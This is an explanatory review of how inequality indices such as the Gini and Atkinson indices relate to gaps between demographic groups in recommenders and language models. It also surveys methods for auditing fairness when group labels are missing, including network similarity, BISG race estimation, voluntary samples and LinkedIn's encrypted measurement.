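*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gini index to compare how accurately language models simulate people from 59 countries, rather than how outputs fall across users. The researchers asked models to answer questions from the World Values Survey as people of a given country, age, sex, education or income would. They scored each country from zero to one by how closely the models' answers matched real ones, and summarised the spread of the scores with the coefficient of variation, the Gini index and two other measures, which largely agreed. Models simulated people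 from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

The finding matters to anyone who wants to replace a survey with a model, but it concerns people the model simulates rather than users it serves. An index over countries also gives a country of three million the same weight as one of 300 million, and it omits inequality within each country. If two users in one country get 50% and 90% of their answers right and two in another get 60% and 80%, the Gini index is 0 over the countries, since both average 70%, but 0.125 over the users. Jian and colleagues avoid a common mistake by publishing average accuracy alongside the index. Without it, a model that simulates every country equally badly would look like a success.

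An index over questions measures something different from an index over users. Suppose a chatbot gets half of all answers right. If it answers the same five of ten questions correctly for everyone, the Gini index is 0 over users and 0.5 over questions. If it answers every question correctly for half the users and none for the other half, the values are reversed. An index over the websites that an AI search tool cites is closer to Twitter's, with publishers in place of authors. It measures how concentrated exposure is among publishers, not whether users get good answers.

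Published per-user indices for chatbots that people actually use are hard to find. One likely reason is the cost of marking answers. Unlike a benchmark, a chatbot's logs don't come with the right answers, so somebody has to mark each response. Marking ten answers from each of 10,000 users would take 100,000 judgements, and the operator would still have to subtract the noise that comes from having so few answers per user. Another language model could do the marking cheaply, but if it marked less accurately in some languages than in others, its errors would appear in the index as inequality between users.

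## Whether the indices rise and fall with measured group gaps

A fall in the Gini index doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between groups, because users in different groups can swap outcomes without changing the index. On a real platform, the two might still usually fall together. Checking this requires demographic labels, because the gap can't be measured without them. Ghosh and colleagues ran the main direct test, using Twitter accounts linked to US voter records.

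### A year of Twitter engagement

The sample contains the 174,600 authors, out of 1.6 million linked accounts, who tweeted in every month of 2021, and it includes 269 million tweets. (The paper's introduction mentions 739,000 users, but its data section and the workshop slides by Ghosh and colleagues both give 174,600.) These authors were very active, averaging about 1,540 tweets each, or more than four a day.

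For each day, the researchers added up the likes and retweets that each author received. They calculated the Gini index and the top 1% share of these totals, and the average total for each group by sex, race, age band and political affiliation. They summarised the differences between the group averages with an average gap and a worst-case gap. The average gap is the mean distance of the group averages from their midpoint. If women average 65 likes and retweets and men average 90, the midpoint is 77.5 and the average gap is 12.5. The worst-case gap, the earlier measure that compares the lowest group average with the highest, is 0.28 in this example.

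Finally, they compared the daily series using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the days in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between total inequality and the average gap reached 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs of attributes, such as race combined with sex. The worst-case gap correlated less strongly with inequality in both cases. Gaps by political affiliation alone had no clear link to inequality. The correlations were mostly stronger when political affiliation was combined with another attribute, but not when that attribute was age.

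The table shows the two highest correlations and two low ones that the researchers plotted as examples. The last column converts each correlation into an estimate of how often, for two days picked at random, the day with more inequality would also have the wider gap. The estimates assume a bivariate normal distribution, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correlation | Where it occurs | Pairs of days that agree |
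|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Highest for pairs of attributes | 79% |
| 0.61 | Highest for single attributes | 72% |
| 0.26 | Weak example, pair of attributes | 59% |
| 0.02 | Weak example, single attribute | 51% |

Even for the attribute with the strongest link, an operator who assumed that lower inequality meant a narrower gap would be wrong for more than a quarter of pairs of days.

### What the Twitter correlation supports

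Ghosh and colleagues recommend inequality measures as a potentially useful proxy for average gaps between groups when nobody can measure the gaps directly. The correlations give this some support, but they may partly be an artefact of how the researchers measured the gaps.

The average gap is measured in raw counts, so if everyone's likes and retweets double, the gap in the example above rises from 12.5 to 25, while the worst-case gap and the Gini index don't change. If Twitter's busy days were also its most unequal days, for instance because a few posts went viral, the average gap and the Gini index would rise together even if the ratio between the groups stayed the same. Changes in activity could also weaken the correlation, because chance inflates the Gini index on quiet days, when raw gaps tend to be small. Dividing each day's average gap by that day's mean would have avoided both problems.

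The worst-case gap is a ratio, so it doesn't have this flaw. Its correlation is weaker, as expected if activity explained part of the stronger result. But the gap depends on only two groups, which may be small, and the resulting noise would also weaken the correlation.

Viral posts can make the Gini index rise and fall with the gap between groups even when neither group is at a lasting disadvantage. Suppose 500 women and 500 men each receive ten likes a day. On Monday one woman's post gets 5,000 extra likes, which raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.33 and the women's average to 20. On Thursday the same happens to a man. The index and the size of the gap are both zero on the other five days, so they are perfectly correlated, yet women and men receive the same number of likes over the week.

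One-off spikes in likes may also explain the higher correlations for pairs of attributes, which define smaller groups. An extra 5,000 likes raise the average by 10 in a group of 500, but by 100 in a group of 50. Ghosh and colleagues suggest instead that the inequality measures may reflect differences between groups that fairness studies usually overlook. Comparing weekly or monthly averages would help to distinguish the two explanations, because one-off spikes affect averages less over longer periods.

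Days are also not independent, since a news story or a popular thread can last for several days. If each series had a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, a year of data would be equivalent to only about 38 independent days for testing a correlation. A correlation would then need to be about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level, instead of about 0.10. The highest correlations would still be well above that threshold, but the 0.26 in the table would not reach it. The researchers used a permutation test because they suspected such dependence. However, the standard version shuffles individual days, which destroys the dependence and makes the results look more certain than they are. Shuffling whole blocks of several weeks would preserve most of it.

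The data also limit the result. The paper's abstract refers to "impression inequality", but the researchers had no impression counts and used likes and retweets instead. These depend on readers' behaviour as well as on Twitter's software, though the researchers see an advantage in them because a platform can't make them more equal just by showing people posts they don't want. Requiring a tweet every month excluded many occasional users, who may be the ones the system serves worst. A sample of US voters also may not represent Twitter's users elsewhere.

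The researchers also did not separate ordinary differences in popularity from unfair treatment, though they suggest that future work might control for follower count. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes another option, setting a target for each person's exposure and calculating a generalized entropy index from the ratio of actual to target exposure. The result is only as good as the targets, which someone has to choose.

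The lack of correlation with the political gap is harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues call it "perhaps a positive outcome", since it suggests that Twitter could reduce inequality without favouring one political side. But a lack of correlation across days doesn't show that a change to the software would be politically neutral. It does suggest that the Gini index would be a poor warning sign of a political gap. The labels may partly explain the result, because they come from state records and list "Conservative" separately from "Republican", and "No Party" separately from "Unaffiliated".

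The biggest limitation is that the correlation is observational. It comes from days that differed in news, posts and readers' moods, but an operator wants to know what happens when it changes the software. A ranking rule that shifts attention from celebrities to smaller accounts could lower the Gini index while widening the gap between women and men, if most of the smaller accounts that gain belong to men. The researchers say A/B tests are needed to settle this. A platform with labels for a sample of its users could run hundreds of such tests and check how often the index and the gap move in the same direction.

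### Choosing a recommender by its Atkinson index

Deng and colleagues come closer to an intervention, because they use an inequality index to choose between recommenders. They work with losses, where a higher number means worse service, and calculate an upper limit on the Atkinson index that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Their method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

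1. Measure the loss for each user in a random sample, and sort the losses.
2. Calculate a band that contains the true distribution of losses in the whole population with 95% confidence.
3. Use the least favourable edge of the band for each part of the Atkinson formula.

In the third step, the index is one minus the ratio of the equally-distributed equivalent to the mean. Suppose the band puts the equally-distributed equivalent between 0.34 and 0.38 and the mean between 0.38 and 0.42. The index is then at most 1 − 0.34/0.42, or 0.19, although the midpoints give only 0.10. The limit holds simultaneously for every ε from 0 up to 1, so the operator can choose a different level of inequality aversion within that range without collecting more data.

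The researchers tested this on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, with 4,050 users and ε = 0.5. Each user's loss combined the share of their five most recent favourites that the system failed to recommend and the share of its recommendations that were not among those favourites. The 100 candidate recommenders differed in the predicted score a film needed to be recommended. The researchers compared two candidates with different limits on the Atkinson index. They report that the one with the lower limit spread losses more evenly, "even for subgroups defined by protected attributes like age and gender", although the method never used those attributes.

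The size of this effect is unknown because the paper includes Lorenz curves but no index values or group averages. It is also unclear from the paper's wording whether the gap between groups narrowed. Losses could become more even within each group while women's average loss stayed just as far above men's.

Losses can be equal but high. For example, a recommender that fails every user completely has an Atkinson index of zero. In a separate experiment on cell images, Deng and colleagues guarded against this by minimising the average loss plus a fifth of the Gini index. They also acknowledge that making losses more equal can harm some users.

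A guaranteed limit on the total index also limits every hidden gap, but the Atkinson index must be below about 0.001 to ensure that every group of 10% of users meets the four-fifths threshold. The film test used a sample of 2,000 users (1,500 according to the appendix). Even if all 2,000 had identical losses, 0.15% of the population could have a loss of zero, with a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. Those users would raise the index to 0.0015, above that limit. A useful guarantee about small groups would therefore need a much larger sample, drawn from the same population that will use the system.

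### Ranking recommenders for individuals and for groups

An operator choosing between systems needs to know whether the system most equal across individuals is also most equal across groups. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, tested this with four small language models that recommended films, job titles and musicians. They ran each model with and without personal attributes such as age and gender in its instructions, which made eight systems per dataset. They scored each user's recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when items the user later chose appeared near the top of the list. They calculated how unequal these scores were across individual users and across groups defined by three attributes at once, such as gender, age and occupation.

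The result partly supports the Twitter study. In all three datasets, the system with the lowest Gini or Atkinson index across individuals also had the lowest across groups. But the individual and group rankings of the other systems matched less reliably, as with three of the film recommenders.

| Film recommender | Average score | Gini, individuals | Gini, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, without attributes | 0.231 | 0.705 | 0.130 |
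| Llama-3.1-8B, with attributes | 0.148 | 0.793 | 0.226 |
| Ministral-8B, with attributes | 0.208 | 0.736 | 0.275 |

Switching from Llama to Ministral would lower inequality across individuals but raise it across groups. The eight systems form 28 pairs. For films, the published Gini figures rank the two systems in the same order for individuals and groups in 19 pairs and in opposite orders in six, and the other three are ties. For jobs and for music, the orders match in 25 of the 28 pairs.

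Rampisela and colleagues conclude that no measure for individuals is a reliable proxy for a group measure. They apply a strict standard, treating two rankings of eight systems as equivalent only if the rankings disagree on at most one pair. If an index only has to usually rise and fall with group gaps, the Gini index does about as well here as in the Twitter data, or somewhat better.

Much of the agreement may come from differences in the systems' average quality. The Gini and Atkinson indices divide by the mean, so a more accurate system tends to look more equal across both individuals and groups. The standard deviation doesn't divide by the mean, and it often ranked the systems differently for individuals than for groups. For films, the system with the lowest average score also had the lowest standard deviation across individuals. An operator comparing equally accurate systems might therefore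 find less agreement than this study did. The group figures are also noisy, because half the groups in the jobs data had seven or fewer users.

### Ten years of book data

Daily data can't show whether an index changes as a gap closes over several years. Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, studied activity from 2007 to 2017 on Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. Among books whose author's gender is known, women wrote about 30% of those that readers added or rated in the early years and just over 50% by 2011. The Gini index across authors was high throughout, and concentration on popular books increased slightly over the decade. An operator watching only the index would have seen no sign that women's share had grown so much.

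The researchers also trained four recommendation algorithms on successive two-year periods and examined the 100 books each algorithm would have recommended to each active reader. For all four, both the Gini index of exposure and the share of recommended books by women rose over time. If the concern was that women got too little exposure, the index rose as the problem shrank, which is the opposite of the pattern on Twitter.

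Vaez Barenji and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation, and a share of books doesn't measure the gap between the average male and female author. The dataset contains about 156,000 men and 88,000 women, so once women had half the activity, the average woman may have been getting more attention than the average man. Both studies can still be right. The Gini index may rise on days when a viral post briefly widens a gap but not reflect a slow change in who gets read, and lasting gaps matter more for disparate impact than brief ones.

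### When a language model chooses the posts

Social networks have begun to use language models to rank posts, which creates another way for a gap to arise. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models choose from 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, sex and other characteristics in a survey. The models were GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all have newer successors. In each trial, a model picked ten posts out of 100. The researchers varied the instruction, for example asking for popular or controversial posts, and whether the model saw only the text or also likes, follower counts and the author's characteristics.

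Gaps appeared even when the models saw only the text. The share of authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. Black authors' share was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Authors on the left and right had a larger share of the chosen posts than of the rest, while those in the centre had a smaller one. Political gaps can therefore arise here too, and these are the gaps the Twitter correlations were least informative about.

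The models favoured long, negative and opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. News and social issues made up 49% of posts by people aged 65 or over but only 15% of posts by people under 25. Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features reduced the typical demographic effect by only about a third. Telling the models who wrote the posts had little further effect once they had the text and the engagement data.

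When the models were given each post's like and retweet counts, the average follower count of the authors they chose rose from about 57,000 to 116,000. Most of the demographic gaps widened at the same time, which fits the Twitter correlation, although older authors lost part of their advantage. So directing more attention to already popular accounts can also widen group gaps.

Pagan and colleagues' study provides a counterexample, in which the gap between the sexes varied with the instructions given to the models but the Gini index did not. They don't report an inequality index, but each model always chose ten posts out of 100, so if a chosen post counts as 1 and any other as 0, the Gini index over posts is 0.90 under every instruction. When the models saw only the text and had to pick popular posts, men's share of the chosen posts was within one percentage point of their share of the rest.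 When the instruction was to pick posts that would provoke debate, men's share of the chosen posts was 11.5 points higher than their share of the rest. If men and women had written equally many posts, this would mean that the models chose about 12.1% of men's posts and 7.9% of women's, a ratio of 0.66, which is well below four-fifths.

An index computed over authors could have changed with the instruction, because a model can select several posts by the same person. The sample also had too few people in some groups for precise estimates (it included only 17 Asian authors), and the models ranked fixed sets of posts without any information about the reader. But adding a sentence to a model's instructions is a realistic change, and here it opened a large gap between women and men without changing the index over posts.

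## Adding group information without labelling each user

An inequality index does not depend on which user has which outcome, so an operator that wants to know whether its system serves women or Black users worse has to add some information about groups. It can do this without a label for every user, by using the links in a social network, names and addresses, totals from a statistics office, or the answers of a few thousand volunteers. It can also try to protect every group above a certain size without finding out who belongs to any of them.

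### Similarity in a social network

People tend to connect with others of the same age, race, religion or education, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Do and colleagues, 2023) uses homophily to replace groups with degrees of similarity. The method places each user at a point in space so that linked users are close together, then gives every pair of users a similarity from 0 to 1 based on their positions. It scales the similarities so that every user carries the same total weight. It then replaces each user's outcome with a similarity-weighted average over all users and calculates a generalized entropy index of these averages.

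If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, smoothing gives everyone their group's mean, and the inequality of the smoothed outcomes is the ordinary between-group component. Liu and colleagues prove that for any other similarities, the total index still splits exactly into the inequality of the smoothed outcomes and a weighted sum of the inequality around each user. The table shows the split for two women with 10 and 20 impressions and two men with 30 and 40, when similarity within each sex is 1.

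| Similarity between a woman and a man | Smoothed outcomes, women and men | GE(2) of smoothed outcomes | Remainder | Total GE(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 and 35 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 21.7 and 28.3 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 25 and 25 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

When links follow sex only loosely, a large gap between the sexes looks small. Links that follow other traits, such as a shared hobby, can also make the gap look larger. Liu and colleagues derive limits on this error for two groups of equal size, when half of all users get a favourable decision. If 60% of men and 40% of women get a favourable decision, and other traits shape the similarities as much as sex does, the true inequality between the sexes is 0.04 on their scale (twice GE(2)), but the method could return anything from 0.01 to 0.28.

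To test the method, the researchers gave favourable decisions only to members of certain groups, then changed as few decisions as possible to bring every user's smoothed outcome up to a set minimum. Among 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election, changing 32% of the decisions reduced inequality between liberal and conservative blogs from 0.85 to 0.04. If the two inequality figures are on the same scale and the two sides are about equal in size, one side still got favourable decisions only two-thirds as often as the other.

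The blogs suit the method because they mostly link to their own side. Their assortativity, which is 0 when links are unrelated to a trait and 1 when they join only people who share it, is 0.81. On the music service Deezer, assortativity for gender is 0.02, and the method balanced recommendations between women and men no better than equalising them across individual users, and far worse than a method that had the labels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network being sparse, since people use Deezer mostly to listen to music, but more links would help only if they tended to join users of the same gender.

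An operator without labels can't calculate assortativity, so it wouldn't know whether its network resembles the blogs or Deezer. It would also have to choose the method's settings without true labels to test them against. In some experiments, the researchers reported the settings that worked best according to the true labels, although they say other settings gave comparable results in one task.

*GRAPHGINI* (2024) instead weights the gap between each pair of users' outcomes in the Gini index by how similar the users are, so the index is high when similar people get different outcomes. If similarity were 1 within each sex and 0 between the sexes, the index would ignore the gap between women and men.

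### Protecting every group above a chosen size

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of error, so its errors on a small group have little effect on training. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show that this problem can grow as users who get poor results leave and the next version of the model learns from fewer people like them. In one example, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of retraining the model gets almost no data from one of them.

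Their remedy needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group worth protecting. The software considers every way of reweighting the users within a certain distance of equal weights, and trains the model for the worst of these. To represent a group containing 10% of users, it would give each member a weight of 10 and everyone else 0. The average squared difference from equal weights is then 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1, or 9. In general it is (1 − p)/p for a group with a share p of users, and this leads to a limit on how far the group's mean can be from the overall mean:

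|group mean − overall mean| ≤ standard deviation × √((1 − p)/p)

This is the GE(2) limit on a hidden gap, written in terms of means. The table applies it to a system whose error rate averages 10% across users, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Smallest protected group | Maximum distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Highest possible error rate for the group |
|---|---|---|
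| 50% of users | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10% of users | 3.0 | 25% |
| 1% of users | 9.9 | 60% |

An operator can therefore protect smaller groups only by accepting a weaker guarantee or by making outcomes more equal across all users. Hashimoto and colleagues use a distance of ((1 − p)/p)² in their proof, which is 81 for a 10% group. This is safe but far larger than necessary, since it would also cover a group as small as 1.2% of users. The limit from the Lorenz curve is tighter. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) applies the same idea to losses.

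In a test on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, minority users were more satisfied with an autocomplete tool trained by this method than with one trained for average performance. Methods designed for a list of known groups don't offer the same protection, because training on those groups gives no direct control over results for unlisted groups (*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, 2026).

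The guarantee is tightest when losses differ much more between groups than within them, but Speicher and colleagues found that nearly all the inequality among the COMPAS defendants was within groups. In such cases, the worst-served 10% may have only the model's errors in common. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that improving results for these people may not help any disadvantaged community and can make the model sensitive to outliers. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) argues that a distance large enough to cover changes in the demographic mix also allows distortions of the data unrelated to demographics. The worst case is then a poor measure of fairness.

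Some of these methods still need group labels. *ProME* (2026) trains a model without them but uses them in the validation data to choose among versions of the model. A method that uses no labels at all only limits how badly any group can fare, so an operator can't use it to tell whether women are served worse than men.

### Searching for badly served clusters

Another approach is to search the data for clusters of similar people who get bad outcomes, and then ask who they are. The best-documented case concerns the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO), which checked whether students with a grant for living away from home did so. From 2012 to 2023, DUO decided whom to investigate using a simple formula that gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. It scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised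 for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) ran a clustering tool on data on 214,599 students from 2014. The outcome they examined was whether the profiling algorithm rated a student high risk. The tool starts with everyone in one cluster, then repeatedly takes the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it into two clusters of students with similar characteristics. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. After the clustering, the researchers used totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

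| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational, living near parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| University, living far from parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |

If background made no further difference within a cluster, these figures would mean that the formula rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others.

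The search itself didn't reveal discrimination. It used the same three characteristics as the formula, so it was bound to find clusters with different risk ratings, even if migration background had been spread evenly across them. The official totals supplied the link to a protected group. An audit in 2023 had already used such totals to find the disparity, so the clustering tested the method. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool alone can't establish prohibited discrimination and present it as a starting point for human experts.

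A search for the most extreme cluster will also find clusters that are extreme only by chance. They therefore searched 80% of the data, tested the clusters on the other 20%, and corrected for the number of tests. In their simulations, combining the separate test data with the correction prevented false alarms.

The official totals deserve more attention than the clustering. Statistics Netherlands counted students by background for each combination of education, age and distance, rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten. DUO never received an individual student's background. A social network could use the same arrangement only if a statistics office could match the network's accounts to official records.

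### Estimated labels

US analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each race, BISG multiplies the probability of that race given the surname by the share of that race's population living in the area, then scales the results to add up to one. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans but one in every 10,000 white Americans. Someone with that surname in that area has a 75% probability of being Black. BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

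An analyst can assign each person to their most likely group, but the errors shrink the measured gap between groups, as in the earlier example of mislabelled accounts. For two groups in one area, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that this happens even when every probability is correct, assuming that a person's name doesn't affect the outcome once race and place are known. Among Florida voters, who report their race when they register, this method overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

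Weighting each person's outcome by their probability of belonging to each group avoids assigning anyone to a single group, but it can still understate gaps. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites small-business loan applications in which the gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when race was estimated with BISG and 2.3 points when it was estimated from photographs.

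Estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared car insurance premiums for Black and white voters in North Carolina. The gap was $2.66 a month with self-reported race and $3.42 with race estimated from names and addresses. Misclassification alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but both the errors and the premiums depended on where people lived, which more than reversed the reduction. The test may exaggerate the effect of location, because the researchers gave each voter the average premium for their postcode, age and sex. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In this study, about 74% of the people assigned to the Black group had reported being Black, but the method found only 65% of all Black voters.

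Without further assumptions, names and addresses determine only a range of possible gaps between groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to calculate that range. Suppose a lender knows the racial mix of applicants in two areas, each with 100 applicants. In the first area, 95 applicants are Black, and the lender approves 60 of the 100. In the second, five are Black, and it approves 80 of the 100.

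In the first area, between 55 and 60 of the approved applicants must be Black, and in the second at most five can be. So the lender approves between 55% and 65% of Black applicants and between 75% and 85% of the others. The gap in approval rates is between 10 and 30 percentage points, and the ratio is between 0.65 and 0.87, so the lender could pass or fail the four-fifths test. If the areas were 70% and 30% Black instead, the gap could range from 60 points against Black applicants to 40 points in their favour.

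Analysts can narrow the range by assuming, as the BIRDiE method and the proof above do, that names don't affect outcomes once race and place are known. This assumption is plausible for many health outcomes but doubtful on a social network, where readers see authors' names and may react to them.

BISG and its earlier extensions need a table of how common each name is in each racial group, which rarely exists outside the United States. Chasalow and colleagues instead asked a language model for lists of names typical of each group, and combined them with data on where the groups live. This produced accurate probabilities in tests on American voters and Lebanese religious sects. The method can therefore be used for countries and groups without official name tables, but it also makes it easier to guess a stranger's religion.

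### A voluntary sample

Asking some users for their group avoids guessing. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of respondents needed. With an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% significance level, it becomes:

n = 7.85 × (σ₁²/q + σ₂²/(1 − q)) ÷ d²

Here q is the small group's share of respondents, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the small group and among everyone else, and d is the gap. The table shows roughly how many respondents are needed to detect a 20% gap when the small group makes up 10% of them. The first row assumes that impressions vary as much within each group as they did among the ten users in the earlier example.

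| Outcome | Small group | Everyone else | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average impressions, ordinary spread | 4,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 |
| Average impressions, standard deviation of 50,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 220,000 |
| Share of authors who reach a given audience | 40% | 50% | 2,100 |
| Correct answers, one question per user | 72% | 90% | 510 |

For detecting a loss of this size, a few thousand labels are more useful than hundreds of thousands of unlabelled records. Detecting it with the Atkinson index would take about 770,000 users per version of a feature, as calculated earlier.

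On a network with celebrities, comparing group averages takes very large samples, so an operator would do better to compare the share of each group that reaches a given audience size. The operator could also invite more people from the small group. If half the respondents belonged to that group, 970 respondents would be enough for the first row, but the operator would need estimated labels or local population figures to know whom to invite.

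These samples are large enough to show that a gap exists, but not that it breaches the four-fifths rule. If the true gap is 30%, showing that it exceeds 20% takes about 11,000 respondents in the first row's case. Detecting smaller gaps also takes large samples. In simulations for clinical models, *KAISEN* (2026) found that 8,000 people per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates. Some groups are too small for any test, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains. If a system refuses half of all users, it would refuse all four members of a group one time in 16 by chance.

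A bigger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when some kinds of users rarely respond.

### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

LinkedIn's engineers tracked the Atkinson index in 2020, and the company now also measures gaps by race. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that about 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. The company considered this sample too small and too self-selected to use alone, so it combines the answers with BISG estimates.

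To protect respondents, the software randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers before using them. For a 10% group this would shrink a 20% gap to about 18%, and an analyst who knows the rate of changes can correct for it. Two teams then carry out the measurement:

1. The fairness team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the outcomes, such as how good each member's recommendations were.
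2. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers in a way that lets them match records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts the outcomes with a method that allows sums without decryption. The fairness team uses the probabilities as weights and adds up the encrypted outcomes for each racial group.
4. The product team decrypts only the group results, and the software deletes the individual records.

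Osoba and colleagues found no sign that a system for ranking members unfairly ranked Black, Hispanic and Native American members below others. In a second system, which recommends items, the quality of recommendations didn't differ significantly among six racial groups.

These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they seem. LinkedIn flags a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two groups with equally precise results, this requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference would. BISG weights may also have understated the gaps, and encryption doesn't correct such errors. The paper doesn't give the size of the gaps. The tests leave out members outside the United States and in some states with strict privacy laws. In the second test, every group's score was below 80% of the score for the system's full test data, which suggests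 that the members included weren't typical.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Privacy cost | What it reveals about a named group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network similarity | Links between users | Links follow the trait that matters | Moderate: uses social ties but assigns no groups | Nothing by name |
| Worst-group training | Outcomes and a minimum group size | The worst-served users resemble a real group | Low | Only a limit on how badly it can fare |
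| Clustering with official totals | User characteristics and outside statistics | The characteristics track group membership | Low if the totals are aggregated | An approximate link between bad outcomes and the group |
| Estimated labels | Names and addresses | Estimation errors are unrelated to outcomes | High: guesses traits without consent | A gap that may be too large or too small, or a range |
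| Voluntary sample | A few thousand answers | Those who answer resemble those who don't | Moderate: sensitive, but given by choice | A direct estimate of the gap with a margin of error |

For a question about a named group, the voluntary sample is usually the best choice, because its main weakness, that people who answer may differ from people who don't, is the easiest to investigate. The operator has the outcomes of everyone it invited, so it can check whether the people who answered have larger audiences or better results than the rest, and reweight the answers if they do. Reweighting can't remove every bias. LinkedIn found that a related correction to its survey gave the right direction for a gap but not a reliable size. An operator that needs the size would do better to draw a random sample of users and try to get most of them to reply.
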